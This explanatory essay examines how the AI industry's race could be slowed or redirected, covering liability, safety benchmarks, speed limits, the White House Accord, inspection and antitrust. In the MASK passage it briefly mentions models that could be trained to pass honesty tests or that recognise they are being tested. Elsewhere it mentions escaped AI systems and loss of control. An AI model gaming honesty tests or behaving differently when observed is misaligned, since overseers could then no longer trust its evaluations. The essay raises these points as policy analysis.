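The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for group agency in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. An agent has some representation of how things are and some motivation about how they should be, and it can act on the two together. It also has to be reasonably consistent, which is harder for a group than it sounds. Suppose that three directors of an AI company agree to release a model only if it is both safe and ready for customers:

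| | Is it safe? | Is it ready? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's views are not, because most directors consider the model safe, most consider it ready, and most oppose releasing it. To act as an agent, the board needs a way to resolve such conflicts. It could vote only on safety and readiness and let those votes decide the release, but it would then release a model that two of its three directors want to hold back. List and Pettit conclude that a group's view can differ from what most of its members think, which is one reason they regard group agents as real.

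A company can meet these conditions. It has a board, managers and budgets, so it can settle disagreements and act on the result. Anthropic did so when it postponed its training run. A company can also keep to a contract after the people who signed it have left.

The field as a whole has no such procedure. Its members disagree about how dangerous AI is and what it is for, and nobody has the authority to commit everyone to an answer. Conferences and trade associations can be agents on a small scale, but they don't direct the rest of the field. The field is therefore not an agent by List and Pettit's conditions, although the selection claim may still be true of parts of it.

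Critch's boards are in trouble because they cannot make decisions together. If companies and governments created a body that could judge the danger and enforce a pause, the field would be more like an agent, and it would also be easier to stop.

### Those who welcome the process

Some writers agree that technology and markets have a direction of their own, and welcome it. The British philosopher Nick Land has argued since the 1990s that capitalism is a runaway process in which trade and technology accelerate each other, and that it is ultimately the same thing as artificial intelligence. Land objects in "Against Orthogonality", a 2013 blog post, that Omohundro treats drives only as means to other goals. Land argues that every ultimate goal in nature began as a means to something else, so the growth of intelligence needs no further purpose. Land doesn't expect humanity to survive this process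 in its present form, but doesn't consider that a reason to restrain it.

Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, is more hopeful about people. Its founders, who include the physicist Guillaume Verdon, see life, markets and AI as successive ways in which matter organises itself to capture and use more energy. They want civilisation to follow this tendency and grow. They think free markets are better than regulators at finding good uses for technology, and that putting a few institutions in charge of AI would be more dangerous than letting it spread. The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) adds that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

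The appeal to lives saved is an ordinary argument about benefits and harms that doesn't depend on the process having a direction. The appeal to nature is weaker, because a process can persist without being good, as an epidemic does. The movement's campaigns against regulation also suggest that its members think people could slow AI down.

### Describing a drive without making it inevitable

Talk of drives is useful when it directs attention to what keeps a trend going. If competitive pressure is behind a chief executive's recklessness, for example, a successor may not act differently. The idea can also help people predict a trend without knowing the details. In Critch's stories, one can predict that automation will spread without knowing whether managers or engineers will lose their jobs first.

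The same language can make a choice look unavoidable. Dafoe discusses the complaint that treating advanced AI as inevitable discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. He answers that people who want to change history need to know where they will meet resistance, so they can put their effort where its effects will last. That is good advice if someone has measured the resistance, but an executive who says competition leaves no choice may only be describing the company's preference.

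Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited. A regulation that stopped half of the dangerous projects would matter a great deal, but on that view it is worthless unless it stops all of them, and so is a delay that can't last forever.

The historical record can also make technology look harder to stop than it was, because systems that people decided not to build leave few traces. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, note that outsiders rarely see such decisions, even though these decisions shape which AI systems are released. Predictions can have a similar bias. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume that AI progress will continue without interruption. Anyone who claims that the ecosystem has a drive would have to show this, among other things. Even in Dafoe's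 clearest case, Japan's rulers followed their own policy for more than two centuries before competition forced them to change it.

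## Ways to redirect the process

People who want to redirect AI research can change what the ecosystem rewards, what researchers try and copy, or how hard companies compete. Some evidence suggests that changing rewards and funding works. DARPA's contests helped turn speech recognition towards statistical models in the 1980s, and in simulations, excluding the least rigorous applicants from grant lotteries improved research. Several company leaders now support slowing the competition, but no one has tried this across the whole industry, so the case for it rests mostly on argument.

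### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push its rivals to adopt them. His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, selection can favour caution, because rivals copy careful companies.

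The history of safety policies partly supports him. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had also asked companies to publish their safety practices before its AI summit in November 2023, so admiration for Anthropic was not the only reason to publish. All three companies later made some of their promises depend on what rivals did, so companies can evidently copy loopholes as well as safeguards.

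Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which leads others to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. He also worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise a practice they care little about, which would mislead other companies about what recruits want.

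Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. The size of that difference matters because if Anthropic fell to third place and recruits kept choosing it for its safety practices, it would have much less reason to stay at the frontier. For now, the main evidence is Amodei's own account, and he runs a company that benefits from the strategy.

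### Liability

Courts can make carelessness expensive by ordering companies to pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI regulation. He and Mowshowitz agree that liability is necessary but not sufficient.

Legal liability isn't sufficient, partly because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and the developer could pay at most $500 billion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $5 billion. A $20 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worthwhile for the public but not for the shareholders. Requiring insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power plants, narrows this gap but can't close it when the possible damage exceeds what insurers can cover.

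Reasonable care is also hard to define if every company cuts the same corners, but courts don't have to accept an industry's habits. In a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for not equipping them with working radios, although most tugs had none. A court could similarly find that the whole AI industry tests too little.

Liability should work best for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for a company to pay for, such as a faulty agent deleting a customer's data. It is least effective against the catastrophes that most worry Amodei and Mowshowitz.

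### Safety benchmarks

A benchmark for safety could make developers compete on safety as they do on coding or mathematics. But it is hard to find a safety score that doesn't rise simply because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks to give each of dozens of models a capability score, then measured how closely various safety scores followed it. Many followed it closely, including scores on popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. Others did not, and more capable models tended to get worse safety scores on a test of dangerous knowledge.

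Suppose that among existing models, a model with 10 more points of capability tends to score 8 points higher on a truthfulness test. If a new model gains 10 points of capability and 9 of truthfulness, only one of those 9 points is evidence that its developer did anything special about truthfulness. A company that advertises all 9 as progress on safety is doing what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing, which means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Users still benefit from the more truthful model. But competition would have produced most of that improvement anyway, so a funder who wants to change the direction of research should spend the money elsewhere.

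Ren and other researchers followed up in 2025 with MASK, a test designed to separate honesty from knowledge. It first asks a model neutrally what it believes, then pressures it to say something else and checks whether its answer changes. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. This shows that benchmark makers can measure a safety trait that doesn't improve automatically with capability, but rewarding the trait might not produce honest models, because developers could train their models to pass this kind of test, and a model might recognise that it was being tested. Fresh questions help more with training to the test than with models recognising it.

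### Money for neglected ideas

Public funders can also pay for research that companies and conferences neglect. In 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began a small programme that supported Geoffrey Hinton and other neural network researchers when most of the field preferred different methods. This precedent is encouraging, but we hear less about the unpopular ideas that received similar support and went nowhere.

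Computing power is now a larger obstacle than salaries. In 2024 the US government began piloting a National AI Research Resource to give academics access to computers, data and models. Nvidia pledged $30 million of technology to it over two years, which is about 0.2 per cent of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2025.

Small sums can still pay for many early tests. If agents bring the cost of trying an idea down to $28,000, as in the earlier example, the $10 million needed to test one computing-heavy idea could pay for about 350 cheaper ones. A sensible programme would therefore start with many cheap tests and reserve a large part of its computing budget for the few ideas that do well. The selection committee would have to accept some ideas that score badly on current benchmarks, or it would fund only the research that companies already favour. In doing so, the committee would also fund many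 ideas that were unpopular for good reasons.

### Safety methods that rivals will copy

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce danger and slowing down those that increase it. In AI, this includes work on understanding models, preventing misuse and defending computer networks. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes safety progress, which lets people develop a given level of capability safely, from better risk evaluation and from restraint in developing capabilities. Funders can support the first two without an agreement between companies, so this approach is much easier to start than a slowdown.

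Publishing the results lets rivals use them. The best precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and their choices are used to train it to give better ones. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, published an influential version in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. Companies later used the method to turn language models into helpful assistants, and it spread throughout the industry.

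Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread because it made models more useful. That made them more profitable and helped start the commercial race around chatbots, so people disagree about whether it reduced the overall danger. In the modified precipice model, both teams choose complete safety if safety work recovers half the speed it takes away, which shows why such methods are still attractive. But that model holds the danger of the finished system constant. If a safety method helps companies build more dangerous systems sooner, its benefit could disappear.

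Competition is less likely to spread a precaution that only adds delay. Companies readily copied a training method that pleased customers, but a 14-day wait before using a new model for research gives customers no benefit they would notice. Precautions of this kind need agreements or laws.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

In the November essay Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five parts:

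1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
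4. A speed limit prevents models from building their own successors without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei doesn't think anyone should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because "all it takes is the defection of one company". A law removes this problem within one country, since a careful company no longer loses ground to domestic rivals that skip precautions. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees for frontier AI, but would let federal law override state law on ordinary matters such as labelling AI content.

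The speed limit could take the form of a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated its effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The table shows median delays to two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

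| Measure | AI research | White-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for every new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

By the same method, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures have wide margins of error and depend on a model of a process that nobody has yet fully observed. The first row also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

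That last assumption matters because Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If the threshold were a 10 per cent improvement, a company could release five upgrades of 4 per cent each, gain 22 per cent in total and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each upgrade with the last model that completed a waiting period, if they could measure capability reliably.

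Whether Congress will act is uncertain. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their Senate leaders have promised comprehensive legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. OpenAI also wants a law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company asked in September for independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that models must pass before release.

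### What should a speed limit measure?

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) warns that politicians alarmed by the speed of AI may shut down a company or ban new models if nobody has prepared a better method. Leicht discusses limiting resources such as computing power, requiring a model to meet safety standards before development continues, and directly limiting the rate of progress. He would eventually combine all three.

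Limits on computing are the simplest to write down. A government could cap the computing power that each company uses for AI research and leave the rest for customers. Leicht thinks companies could game such limits fairly easily, for example by labeling research as customer service. Better algorithms also weaken a cap over time. If they halved the computing needed for a given result every four months, a company under a fixed cap could do eight times as much research after a year.

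Lifland nevertheless prefers these caps to rules that block a model until its developer shows that it is safe enough. He doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgements about safety, given how little anyone knows about assessing the risk. The choice therefore depends on whether inspectors would be better at telling research from ordinary use or a safe model from a dangerous one. At present, records of what chips are doing are probably easier to check than a model's safety, though companies would have a reason to disguise those records.

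OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence would require a developer to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, an approach Lifland distrusts. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. The limit could also rise as people's own abilities grew.

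OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that came next. If every one of these probabilities is one in eight, the model's perplexity is 8. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

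Perplexity is harder to game than a popularity ranking and doesn't require anyone to write test questions. To compare companies, though, an inspector would have to test all their models on the same unseen text and allow for differences in how the models split it into tokens. More seriously, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing programs or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could obey a limit on perplexity while its models became more dangerous. Regulators would also need to test specific abilities.

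OpenAI has not proposed where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what the penalty would be. Its statement is so far a non-binding agreement in principle, although the company accepts that more capability is not always better.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

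The accord mentions the possibility of later laws or regulations. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

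Six companies signed the accord, so it is broader than any one company's policy, and employees and journalists can hold the signatories to a public promise. But it doesn't limit speed, and Nvidia sells more chips when the other signatories race. The accord's effect would be easier to see if it led a company to make a sacrifice it had not already planned. Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators more than two weeks earlier, so its compliance on that point is weak evidence of the accord's effect.

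### Why agreements need inspectors

A company that keeps a promise to slow down loses if a rival secretly breaks it. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint is therefore easier to sustain when companies can quickly see what their rivals are doing. Arms control suggests that monitoring matters in practice. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors visit bases and watch weapons being destroyed, and the two superpowers eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles.

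AI development resembles both cases. Inspectors can count chips and find large data centres, much as they could count missiles. But the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, just as the same laboratory equipment can produce vaccines or weapons. A waiting period is particularly hard to check from outside because the company may already be running the new model, and would break the rule only by using it for forbidden work.

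In the September essay, Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic has since begun working with some embedded evaluators.

METR had this access at Anthropic for eleven weeks, which allowed it to challenge the company's account of how much AI was speeding up its research. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. Evaluators would depend less on the company's permission if they had a legal right to report to a government agency, and less on the company's money if that agency funded them through a fee on the industry.

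Inspections can deter cheating without catching every breach. Suppose a company gains 10 units by secretly breaking an agreement if no one notices, but loses 40 if someone does, because its rivals then resume the race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 20 per cent. But false alarms can cause as much trouble as missed breaches. If inspectors have a 2 per cent chance of wrongly accusing a company each month, there is a 38 per cent chance of at least one false accusation within two years. An agreement that collapsed at the first accusation probably wouldn't last long, so agreements also need a way to investigate accusations before anyone retaliates.

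### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could qualify. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

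The subscribers would have to prove that there was an agreement, since companies can act alike or say similar things without one. Anthropic's decision to postpone its own training is easier to defend than a joint decision would be. The race models suggest that restraint works best when rivals coordinate, but coordination creates the legal risk.

Companies that agree to limit AI capability might violate antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence, holding that Congress should decide whether competition was harmful. Companies can still share safety research or report security flaws to one another, which restricts competition much less than an agreed limit on capability.

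Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would allow companies to discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver, and *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was also prepared to slow down without waiting for Congress. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which most of the experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could identify which conversations regulators consider legal, although it wouldn't necessarily stop private lawsuits. A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

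### China and the American lead

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Trump has refused to slow down because he wants to keep the lead over China, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. John Strand, the owner of a security firm, told TechRadar in a feature also called *Pacing the Frontier* that neither side will hold back unless it expects its rival to do the same.

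Amodei thinks the United States can slow AI development somewhat without losing its lead if it blocks exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stops Chinese companies from renting American data centres remotely, and protects its models from theft. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of a stronger one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slower American progress would itself slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less valuable secrets to steal.

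Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and cuts its speed by half. If China continues at full speed, the lead lasts 18 months. If China slows by a fifth because it has less to copy, the lead lasts 30 months. But Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research soon and negotiate an international slowdown. He wants research to resume only if the negotiations fail, and then as slowly as the competition permits. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

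Export controls could make such a deal harder by adding to Chinese suspicions, or easier by giving the United States something to trade. No comparable negotiation on AI has tested either effect. As a small first step, the White House agreed with China in September on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei's November essay. A hotline can't verify a slowdown, but it could help prevent one side from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack.

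### The costs of slowing down

Slowing AI would delay its benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 6 million more deaths.

That is a terrible loss, but it is about 0.07 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. If the worst plausible disaster would kill a million people, no reduction in its probability could justify the same delay. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how bad a disaster could be and whether more time would make it less likely. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on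 alignment could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are capable enough for researchers to see what goes wrong. If companies did no extra safety work during a delay, it would lose those lives without making a disaster less likely.

Regulation can also protect the companies that are already ahead. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it would take about 0.3 per cent of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2025, but half of a start-up's $100 million budget. Exempting developers who use less than a certain amount of computing would help start-ups, but it would also encourage them to find ways to build dangerous models just below the threshold. A rule that slows the frontier can instead let smaller companies catch up, so laws with the same aim could entrench or weaken the leaders.

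Governments might not enforce the rules, because they are competing too. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and an administration that believes this will be reluctant to block a leading American model. Companies would also press the regulator for leniency whenever a foreign rival caught up. Amodei's proposal lets an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially. If Congress also set a 60-day minimum, companies would gain less by lobbying the agency, although they could still ask Congress to change the law.
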